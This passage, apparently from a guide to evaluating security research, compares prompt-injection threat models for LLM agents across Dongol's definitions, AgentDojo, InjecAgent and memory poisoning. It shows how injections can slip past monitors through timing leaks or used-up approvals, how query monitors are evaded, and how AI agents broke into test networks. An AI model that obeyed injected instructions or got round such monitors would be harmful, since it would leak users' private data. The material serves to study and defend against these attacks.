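This definition allows for disclosures that the user intended. In Dongol's example, a user wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who has not requested a meeting injects an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. Dongol counts the assistant as secure, since the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. Ruan and colleagues would have to count this as a successful attack, because the user had not authorised that message. If the injection also extracts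 a password reset code, the assistant fails under both definitions.

The definition can also be too permissive. Dongol gives the example of an agent whose task is to tell the attacker whether a guess at a secret is correct. An injection makes the agent send the whole secret, but the agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them even without the injection. Dongol also gives a stricter version of the definition, under which this agent does not count as secure.

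Other verdicts depend on what the attacker can observe. In one of Dongol's cases, the user approves the exact text of each reply, and the monitor lets the agent send only that text. An injection tells the agent to send private data instead. The monitor blocks the message unless the data matches the approved reply, and then the message leaves one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who can also time them learns whether the data matches. If the user approves any use of the email tool instead of the exact text, the defense fails against both attackers, because the injected message can use up the approval first.

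Another design uses two models. One plans and never sees untrusted content, and the other reads that content but has no tools. Labels follow private data through the system, and the monitor refuses to send anything labelled private. Dongol proves this design secure however the reading model behaves, provided that the attacker cannot see refused requests. If the attacker can see them, a refusal can leak the data.

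The threat models also differ on memory. Dongol proves that a monitor can prevent leaks through messages if an injection can trigger only single tool calls. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws the tools an injection could use. In the memory scenario of Ruan and colleagues, the attacker's text is already in the agent's memory when the session begins. If the monitor treats that memory as trusted, the agent may never trigger the withdrawal, and the attack can go ahead. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes fresh sessions. Ruan and colleagues leave out how the text got into memory, so a defence that keeps such text out of memory would get no credit in their test.

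Their results also show that a single score for "prompt injection" can mislead, because a defence's effect can depend on the type of attack. SecureClaw, an existing defence that filters the text entering the model, left the success rate of direct injection at 66%, the same as with no defence, but cut the success rate of attacks using poisoned skills from about 60% to 47%.

### Threat models inside benchmarks

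Many authors use an existing benchmark and adopt the threat model built into its design. AgentDojo, for example, has four simulated environments, for office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each combines user tasks with attacker goals, for a total of 629 test cases. The user is honest, and the attacker's text goes into placeholders where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

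Some of AgentDojo's assumptions favour the attacker. It places the injection in the output of a tool that the user's task requires, so an agent that does the task properly will read it. The standard attack also uses the correct names of the user and the model. Real attackers can't always count on either. Other assumptions favour the defender. Each session contains only one user task, and the standard attack is a generic message not tailored to any particular defence, although Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add their own attacks.

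With the tool filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in only 7.5% of cases, but this rate depends partly on AgentDojo's mix of tasks. Many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something, so the filter removes the tools the attacker needs. The filter cannot help in the 17% of cases where the user's task requires every tool the attack does. It might also fail if the user gave the agent several tasks in a row, because an injection could make the agent wait until a later task requires the right tools.

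In InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. InjecAgent assumes that the agent has already chosen the right tool and received the attacker's text, so the benchmark cannot measure defences that stop the agent from fetching that text. The attacker-controlled field contains only the instruction. The paper names this as a limitation, because a real attacker could hide the instruction in an ordinary review, where it might be harder to detect. The attacker's goal takes at most two steps.

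The choice of user tasks also involves assumptions. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. On these tasks, a defence can ignore everything in outside content with little loss of performance. Real users also ask agents to follow a configuration file or to choose between two actions based on what a document says. Such tasks require outside content to influence the agent's actions, so a defence that suppresses this influence prevents the agent from completing them.

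The name "AgentDojo" is not enough to identify a test, because researchers who reuse a benchmark may change it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models in all four AgentDojo environments and uses the benchmark's own conditions for success. Narisetty and colleagues used the first eight user tasks from three of the environments. In the office environment, no attack succeeded against their small model even without a defence, so those cases could not show whether the defence worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 task combinations in AgentDojo, which suggests that the benchmark has grown since 2024, when it had 629 cases.

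A benchmark also can't show how a product will be deployed. According to Dongol, AgentDojo's software meets two of the seven deployment assumptions, because it executes every tool call itself and can check each call and each reading first. Authors who rely on the other five have to show that their own system meets them.

### The email assistant's threat model

The invented email paper reports that its filter stopped all 100 planted instructions. The paper could include the following threat model. The last column shows whether omitting an entry would change what a reader can conclude from that result.

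| Item | Entry | Does leaving it out change the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Honest. Text that the user types is trusted. The paper does not cover text that the user pastes in from elsewhere. | Yes, if users often paste text, because the filter checks only incoming mail. |
| Assets | The assistant sends or forwards mail only as the user asked, and reveals nothing from the inbox to anyone else. The accuracy of summaries is out of scope. | Yes. A reader might think that the filter also prevents misleading summaries. |
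| Trust labels | System prompt: trusted. Subject lines, message bodies, attachments and senders' display names: untrusted. | Yes. An assistant that trusts attachments has an unguarded way in. |
| Attacker writes to | All parts of any number of emails sent from the attacker's own address, but no one else's mail. | Yes, if the 100 test emails had instructions only in their bodies. |
| Attacker observes | Any mail that the assistant sends to the attacker, and when it arrives. Not the filter's output. | Yes. Replies could show the attacker which wording got through. |
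| Knowledge of the defence | Complete, including a copy of the filter. | Yes. Fixed emails say little about an attacker who can rehearse against the filter. |
| Model's obedience | The assistant follows any instruction that gets past the filter. | Yes. Otherwise the assistant's own caution could explain the result. |
| Memory | The assistant keeps nothing between requests. | Yes, if the product does keep notes, since one email could then affect later requests. |
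| Out of reach | The weights of both models, the system prompt, the assistant's code, the mail server and the user's account. | Probably not. Few readers would expect a text filter to protect these. |

The entry on obedience changes what the authors should measure. If the assistant would have ignored 90 of the 100 instructions anyway, the filter made a difference in at most ten cases. Under the assumption in the table, the authors would count the instructions that remain after filtering, whatever the assistant does with them. This is a harder test for the filter, but the result would still apply if the company switched the assistant to a different model.

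The filter needs the same scrutiny because it is also a language model that reads the attacker's text. Narisetty and colleagues note that an attacker can inject instructions into such a model too. Denying the attacker access to the filter's weights does not prevent this, because the attacker can still write its input.

Researchers studying an email assistant also have to decide what the user has authorised when a request refers to the content of an email. A user might say, "If this is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." The email then has to influence what the assistant does, and a filter that removes everything resembling an instruction may delete the meeting request the user wanted handled. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for defences that restrict an agent's actions. Researchers could exclude these tasks, but they would have to say so, because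 many people would want an email assistant for them.

Once the authors adopt this threat model, their 100 emails no longer test the defense against the right attacker, because the attacker in the table has a copy of the filter and the authors wrote the emails without trying them against it. To keep the experiment as it is, they would have to change the table's entry on knowledge to "none" and claim only that the filter stopped 100 instructions from people who did not know it was there.

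## Arguing that an attack matters in practice

The email assistant's threat model describes an attacker who has a copy of the filter, but it gives no reason to think that such a person exists or would attack. Authors usually give that reason in the introduction with a motivating scenario, which briefly describes who would use the attack, against what, and why. Some cite recorded incidents or tests on deployed systems, some estimate costs, and others only describe what could happen.

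### The stop sign and other stories

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, challenged the scenarios that researchers then used to justify work on adversarial examples. They found that well over fifty papers, mostly on defences, followed the same "standard rules", under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen ordinary input and may change it only slightly, as measured by some norm. They asked whether anyone attacking a real system would have to follow these rules, and whether that attacker would have an easier option.

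The most common scenario was a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. But an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The cars' designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs over.

Other scenarios had similar problems. In one, an attacker alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the cheque with the transaction would notice, so ordinary forgery may work better. In another, a driver alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The driver could instead use a spray meant to overexpose the photograph, which would also defeat a human reviewer. Malware authors have a reason to evade classifiers, but they can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working, so they have no reason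 to stay close to the original.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack with imperceptible changes to its input, and found no compelling case. They did find real attacks where the changes can be noticeable. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detectors, and viewers tolerate the result.

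The choice of scenario affects the result of a test. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digit recognition that nobody had yet broken when the change to each pixel was limited. When they let the attacker alter the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable, the defence failed every time. An even simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

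They also described an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the model's error rate on such inputs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the number of errors usually matters less in security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and that designers should choose a model by estimating how often attackers will be present.

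The paper makes such a comparison and finds that one defended image classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time. At that share, the accuracy gained on attacked inputs has to be about 13 times the accuracy lost on ordinary ones for the defense to break even. Readers can compare such a threshold with the share of attacks in a real system's traffic.

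### What attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% evaluated their methods on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% experimented on real machine learning systems, and 27% never mentioned economics. Apruzzese and colleagues do not fault the individual papers. An experiment on a standard set of images can reveal a real weakness, but if researchers rarely test anything else, they learn little about which weaknesses people exploit.

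Their first case study describes how Facebook fights spam. One layer of defence looks for automated behaviour, a second for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for unusual activity. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and the classifiers that researchers tend to attack are mostly used there. An attack that needs thousands of rapid queries to fool a content classifier might never get past the first layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The case study explains the system's design but does not measure how often spammers succeed.

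For the second case study, the researchers looked at phishing pages from among the 9,174 pages that a security company's commercial detector was uncertain about in July 2022. Two of the researchers reviewed half of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. Most of the tricks were crude, such as blurred logos (23 pages), cropping (20) and leaving out the company name (16). The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had calculated gradients to make these pages, though they could not rule it out.

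This sample probably understates how common sophisticated attacks are. It contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, but a skilled attacker would aim for a page that the detector confidently accepts, which would never have reached the analysts. Incident databases also miss attacks that go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database when it held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

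Authors who cite "real-world attacks" may also mean tests by researchers. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, discuss four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In the only criminal case, two fraudsters in China used a modified phone to feed deepfake images into a face recognition system, then issued fake tax invoices under the false identities. The other three were the work of security researchers. They found code and passwords that the face recognition company Clearview AI had left exposed, copied the email security company Proofpoint's spam detector using scores that it attached to messages, and, at Kaspersky, attacked their own company's malware detector. Such tests show that an attack on a real product was possible, but the tax fraud is better evidence that somebody found an attack worth the effort.

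### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include the costs to the attacker and the defender. Researchers would estimate how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's likely benefit against the cost of attacking. They would then combine that likelihood with the damage to estimate the risk, and compare the risk with the cost of a defence. They would need to estimate the attacker's gain and the victim's loss separately, because the two are often unequal.

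For an attack that somebody develops once and then sends to many targets, the attacker's side of this can be written as

$$G = n(sB-c)-D$$

where *G* is the attacker's expected gain, *n* the number of attempts, *s* the chance that one succeeds, *B* the benefit from a success, *c* the cost of one attempt and *D* the cost of developing the attack.

Suppose a fraudster sends planted instructions to 10,000 users of the invented email assistant, at a tenth of a cent each, and earns $500 from every forwarded invoice. A generic message that costs nothing to develop and works once in 100,000 attempts would make an expected profit of $40. A message tuned against a copy of the filter works once in 1,000 attempts, but an expert needs two weeks to develop it, at a cost of $8,000, so the fraudster would expect to lose $3,010. With 20,000 users, the tuned message would be expected to make a profit, so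 the risk depends on the assistant's popularity as well as the filter's quality.

*D* is often the hardest term to estimate. Many papers measure effort by the number of queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues' third case study suggests that this can mislead. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, and four teams succeeded completely.

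| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two experts, who finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably with little human work |

The winning attack used the fewest queries, and the fourth-placed one used by far the most. Ranking the attacks by human effort may nearly reverse that order. The number of days is only a rough measure of effort, since nobody recorded how many hours the teams worked, and the winners spent some of those days waiting to see what others would do.

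Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. That would keep *n* small in the formula, and the attacker would have to pay *D* again for each new version.

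### What outsiders can reach

An attack can also be unrealistic because the attacker could not obtain what it requires. Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a 2023 USENIX paper in which a hospital employee opens a patient's record improperly, then makes other requests to hide this from a detector. The paper assumes that the employee knows the detector's internals, which doctors and nurses would not normally know. The share of covering requests that escaped detection also fell from 100% when the employee knew every record request in the hospital to 25% when the employee knew only some of them.

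Even 30% of the requests would be about 24,700 a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140 a week. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts only one request per patient and ignores what the doctor learns from colleagues, but 24,700 is still far higher.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) looked for such gaps across six kinds of attack. They listed what research on each kind assumes the attacker can know, change or observe. They then surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, asking whether outsiders could reach the training data, send inputs, see outputs or obtain the model in a project the respondent worked on.

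| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and the model | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, but not the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (learning general properties of the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

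Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack are relevant in practice, meaning that some respondents' systems gave outsiders the necessary access. This does not show that anyone had attacked those systems. The figures for poisoning and backdoors may be too high, because an outsider who can read training data cannot necessarily change it. But they may also be too low, because attackers can work through public sources or other companies' models, and almost half of the respondents adapted models that somebody else had trained.

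Researchers often assumed that attackers could alter more training data than they could in practice. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier survey, 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed even more. But 30.3% of the people Grosse and colleagues surveyed used no training data from public sources, and another 20.4% got less than a tenth of their training data from them. Even these shares overstate what an attacker could probably alter, because altering all the public data would require controlling every public source.

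The survey found a similar mismatch for queries. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Of 40 papers on model stealing, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000, and 12.2% of respondents set a limit in that range. Respondents' systems more commonly allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (about 16%).

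This second mismatch is less serious than it looks because existing attacks already apply to many systems. The papers report how many queries an attack needs, and an attack that needs 500 also works on a system with no limit. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries. Attacks that work with only a few queries would cover up to 16% more, which is a good reason to try to develop them.

These percentages are rough. Respondents described their own systems, about a fifth skipped the question on queries, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

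### The case for the worst case

Those who favour worst-case assumptions can accept most of this evidence. Attackers blur logos because it works, and may switch to a better method once it stops working. A record of past attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a new defence will hold up. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves consider it appropriate to test against attackers with perfect knowledge, and cite evidence that attackers with limited knowledge can be nearly as dangerous. Many researchers also object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power.

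Some research has a purpose other than predicting crime. When Berlin discussed Battista Biggio's work on attacks, Biggio replied that his group had never expected to get past a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that models that read a program's raw bytes were much less secure than people thought.

An experiment by Eykholt and colleagues shows how the right assumption depends on the claim. They attacked an image classifier 100 times with a method that needs only the model's outputs. Every attack succeeded, after an average of 72 queries. They then added a monitor to detect series of nearly identical queries, and it caught 87 of the attacks before they succeeded. But the monitor stored only the last 50 queries, so almost every attack succeeded again once the attacker put enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones.

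A defence paper would be wrong to claim that this monitor stops the attack, and only a test with an informed attacker would reveal the error. Someone assessing present risk would draw a different conclusion from the same experiment, because the monitor catches people who run the published attack unchanged and forces everyone else to guess the size of its memory and make extra queries. That may be enough protection for a company choosing where to spend its security budget.

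Worst-case assumptions about what an attacker knows don't make up for testing a defence against the wrong changes. Gilmer and colleagues defeated a digit classifier that had withstood attackers who knew everything about it, as long as they obeyed a limit on how much they changed each pixel. They mainly objected that papers let the attacker change too little, while Grosse and colleagues found that papers often give the attacker too much access. A defence paper can address both problems by testing an informed attacker who may make any change that real attackers make, and by stating separately how many systems would give an attacker that much information.

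A claim of present risk needs other evidence. If the email paper's introduction stated that companies are losing invoices to planted instructions today, tests on a copy of the filter would not support that claim, however many attacks succeeded. The paper would need to report either actual incidents or both successful tests on products that companies use and a reason to think attackers would profit.

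### When expertise becomes cheap

Most of the practical evidence above dates from 2021 to 2023, when a sophisticated attack usually required a skilled person's time. AI agents can now do some of that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older model never succeeded. In the institute's April test on a smaller, weakly defended network, the first model to get all the way through did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

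According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article on the test, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the attacker because no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use. Criminals may soon have models without such safeguards, since people can run and modify open-weight models. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks.

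If an agent could tune the fraudster's message against the filter for $50 instead of $8,000, the expected loss of $3,010 would become a gain of $4,940. This is an extrapolation, because breaking into a network is a different task from fooling a filter. But arguments based on the evidence that attackers prefer crude tricks, or on the weeks that experts spent on the phishing competition, have become weaker, because both reflect a high *D*. Anyone who dismisses an attack because it takes an expert now has to consider whether an agent could do the expert's work.

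The stop sign argument is largely unaffected, because knocking over a sign is still cheaper than computing an attack. Limits on access also remain, since even a cheap expert can't send more queries than a system accepts. However, many models and training sets are out of reach only because they sit on a company's private network, and that protection is weaker if an agent can break in for $50. An intruder who gets that far may not need to fool a model at all. Eykholt and colleagues make this point about the hospital, where anyone with technical access to study the detector could probably bypass it.

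For LLM agents, the survey by Grosse and colleagues is a poor guide. It did not cover prompt injection, and it excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Email assistants are also more exposed than many of the surveyed systems, because they are designed to take input from anyone who knows the user's address. The main uncertainty is then how much it costs to produce a message that works. The email paper could measure this by giving an agent a copy of the filter and a fixed budget, and reporting how much the agent spent before an instruction got through.

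## Describing the data

The invented email paper does not say where its 100 test emails came from. Readers could not detect two possible problems from the score alone. If the emails were ten instructions reworded ten times each, the filter faced far fewer than 100 different attacks. If the emails were also used to adjust the filter, its success would be weak evidence that it works on new emails.

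Researchers normally split a dataset into training data, which the model learns from, and test data, which they use to measure its performance. The test data stand in for the inputs the model will process in use. Data leakage occurs when training includes test data or information that would not be available in use. Leakage raises the score because the model can rely partly on memory. A score can also be too high without leakage if the test data are easier than real inputs.

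A reader needs to know seven things about a security dataset.

| Item | What to state | How it can inflate a result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the malicious and the harmless examples came from | If they came from different places, the model can learn to tell the places apart. |
| Collection dates | When the examples appeared, and which kind of date the authors used | The model may learn from attacks that came after the ones in the test. |
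| Labelling method | Who or what decided which examples are malicious, and how often a check agreed | Authors who keep only the clear cases get an easier test. |
| Class balance | The share of malicious examples in training, in testing and in real use | A test with few harmless examples gives a detector few chances to raise false alarms. |
| Duplicates | How the authors looked for copies and near-copies | The model can recognise a test example it has memorised. |
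| Split | Whether the authors divided the data at random, by date or by type of attack, and which part they used for tuning | A random split puts close relatives on both sides. |
| Licence | Whether other people may use the data and pass them on | The score doesn't change, but errors last longer if outsiders cannot check the data. |

### Data problems in thirty papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020; published by USENIX Security in 2022) checked 30 papers for ten common pitfalls. The papers came from the four security conferences, covered topics from malware to ad blocking, and relied heavily on machine learning. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Four of the ten directly concern data. The shares below come from the shorter version, *Pitfalls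 in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), and count only papers that had the pitfall throughout.

| Pitfall | Meaning | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system would meet in use | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on patterns unrelated to the security problem | 20% |
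| Label inaccuracy | The labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |

If papers with a partial problem count too, sampling bias rises to 90% and data snooping to 73%.

Data snooping is Arp and colleagues' term for data leakage, which can be hard to notice. Some researchers try out features or settings on the test set before the final test. Others ignore dates, or remove outliers using statistics from the whole dataset. A common mistake is to calculate how rare each word is across all the data before splitting it, so the training features reflect the test examples.

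The 30 papers were not a random sample, and the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The figure for spurious correlations is probably too low, because many papers included no explanation of their model's decisions for the reviewers to judge. Of the 135 authors the team contacted, 49 replied, and all 49 accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own paper.

An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how sampling bias can inflate a malware detector's results. They combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets, a mixture researchers can easily end up with if they ignore where apps come from. DREBIN, a well-known detector, found 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, DREBIN found 84.6%. Accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because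 most of the apps were harmless.

Malware on Google Play may be better hidden, which could explain some of this drop. But the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app in the first dataset, so the detector had partly learned to recognise apps from Google Play.

### Splitting by time

Malware comes in families of related variants. If researchers split their data at random, most families end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector only has to recognise variants of programs in its training data. In use, it also has to detect families that appeared after it was trained.

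Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- every training example must be older than every test example;
- within each period, the malicious and harmless examples must have the same dates, or the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones;
- the share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

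They tested DREBIN and a second detector, MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Their measure was the F₁ score, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of malware found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is high only if both are high. In all four settings below, 10% of the apps were malware.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
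|---|---|---|
| Random parts of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The choice of split can also change which method looks best. Based on the scores in their original papers, MaMaDroid scored higher than both DREBIN and a third detector, which uses deep learning. Under the three rules, MaMaDroid came last and the deep learning detector came first, with a score of 0.64.

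Class balance had an even larger effect. Pendlebury and colleagues trained a version of MaMaDroid on data that were 90% malware. It scored 0.30 on a test with 10% malware and 0.96 on a test with 90%. It found the same share of the malware in both tests, but the second contained far fewer harmless apps that could set off a false alarm.

The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that performance may be inconsistent over time even with retraining. This addresses the objection that two years without an update is too harsh a test because companies retrain their detectors.

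The size of the effect varies with the task. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), average accuracy at sorting Android malware into types fell from 74.9% with a random split to 56.4% with a time split. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F₁ score of an established malware detector fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 over a test period of about 18 months.

A time split can also be too easy. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports on network intrusion detectors trained on the earliest 70% of each attack type and tested on the rest. One neural network found 96.2% of the attacks, compared with 99.9% under a random split. But when the researchers left an entire attack type out of training, the network found only 18.2% of the attacks of that type on average. To support a claim that a detector finds new types of attack, researchers therefore have to leave whole types out of training, whatever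 their dates.

Two datasets that follow Pendlebury's rules may still not be comparable. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on two Android datasets that both followed the rules. All five scored higher on one dataset than on the other, even over the same years. In the easier dataset, an app was labelled malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while the threshold in the other was four. A stricter threshold probably selects malware that is easier to recognise.

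The datasets also dated apps differently. One used the day somebody first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and the other used the build date stored in the app, which attackers can change. Chow and colleagues found that VirusTotal dates matched Google Play publication dates poorly, and they recommend that researchers studying an app market use its publication dates. Of the Android datasets they surveyed, 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

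A paper can cover much of this in a few sentences. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) dates files by the week they were first submitted to VirusTotal and reserves the last weeks of the training period for tuning. It acknowledges that half of its test files are malware and describes a planned second analysis at more realistic ratios, including about one malicious file to 55 harmless ones. It also includes one random split to show how much random splitting would have inflated the result.

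### Code with the wrong labels

Many researchers train models to find vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. The usual task is to decide whether a single function, a named block of code, is vulnerable. To get labels with little effort, dataset creators collect code changes that fixed a known flaw and label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. But a fix often requires changes to functions that were not vulnerable. For example, if a fix adds an input to one function, every function that calls it needs an edit.

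In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) combined their own checks of such labels with figures from an earlier study. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions. They had to leave out ReVeal, a dataset used in 22 of the 81 papers they surveyed, because its creators had not published the identifiers needed to trace each function to its fix.

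| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct: Ding and colleagues | The same: Risse and colleagues | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 12.7% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% | 0.6% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 3.3% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | Not checked | 18.9% |

The two sets of figures differ partly because the samples were small and partly because the studies counted vulnerable functions differently. Ding and colleagues, for instance, did not count a function as vulnerable if the flaw was spread over several functions. In both sets, a large share of the labels was wrong.

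Ding and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if the flaw's entry in the public database pointed to it. In their checks, 86% of labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. They removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing, and split the data by date.

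StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F₁ score of 68.3% when trained and tested on BigVul. The abstract of the PrimeVul paper contrasts this with 3.1% on PrimeVul, but that model was trained on BigVul. When trained on PrimeVul, it scored 18.1%, which is the fairer comparison. Cleaner data explains only part of this smaller gap, because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%) than in BigVul (about 4.5%), and that alone lowers precision.

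Accuracy is a misleading measure of how well models find vulnerabilities in PrimeVul. StarCoder2 classified 97.0% of the test functions correctly, but a program that called every function harmless would have scored 97.3%. The models tested date from early 2024 or before, so their scores don't indicate what current models can find.

Risse and colleagues raised a deeper objection that better labels cannot resolve. One function in DiverseVul divides by a number it receives from the code that calls it, so whether it can crash from dividing by zero depends on that code. All 151 functions that the team confirmed as vulnerable could be judged only with outside information of this kind. For 82 of 90 supposedly safe functions, the team could also invent a setting in which the function would be vulnerable. Yet 88% of the papers they surveyed asked models to judge functions in isolation.

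Models may have done well on this task by using clues unrelated to security. A simple classifier given only word counts, not the order of the code, reached an F₁ score of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published method reached 0.96. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, against 0.48. A high score on BigVul is therefore possible without analyzing the code, but the experiment does not show that the published models worked this way. The study did not include PrimeVul, but that dataset also presents functions in isolation, so the objection about missing context applies to it too.

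These problems persist in 2026. *VulValidate* (2026) reports that 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable in widely used datasets also appear with the label "not vulnerable". Most of these conflicts are between datasets, so researchers who merge datasets may train models on contradictory labels. According to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), most datasets for which leakage is relevant report no effective protection against it.

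Adding context has created new problems. *From SFT to RL* (2026) found that several datasets described as including context lack it for most of their examples. Another dataset uses the eventual fix to select the surrounding code, which leaks the location of the flaw. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) supplies context but keeps only functions of up to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) so that older models can be included. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions are longer than that.

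Some newer tests give an AI agent the entire code of a project. *VulnGym* (2026) provides human-verified paths from where input enters the code to the operation that does the damage. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes planting flaws in working projects and pairing each flaw with a program that triggers it. The program would establish whether the label is correct, though planted flaws may differ from accidental ones.

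### Attack prompts and agent tasks

In tests of LLMs and agents, the dataset is often a list of harmful requests or a set of simulated tasks. The number of cases can greatly overstate their variety. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, for example, contain only 62 different attacker instructions. If researchers train an injection detector on a random 80% of these cases and test it on the rest, every instruction in the test will almost certainly be in the training data too, because each one occurs in 17 cases. The detector could then get a perfect score by memorising the 62 instructions. To test it on new attacks, the researchers would have to keep some instructions out of training.

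A list that many papers reuse loses value even if nobody trains on it. Arp and colleagues point out that as researchers get to know a public dataset, they build that knowledge into new methods. For example, a filter designer who has read the standard list of jailbreaks will probably block the ones on it. Arp and colleagues recommend adding newer data to any test on a well-known dataset.

Synthetic data need their own description. Evertz and colleagues advise authors who train on LLM-written text to report how much they used and how it differs from real text. The same information is useful for test data. If one LLM wrote all the malicious emails in a test set, they may share a style that a filter can detect but that a human attacker would not have to use.

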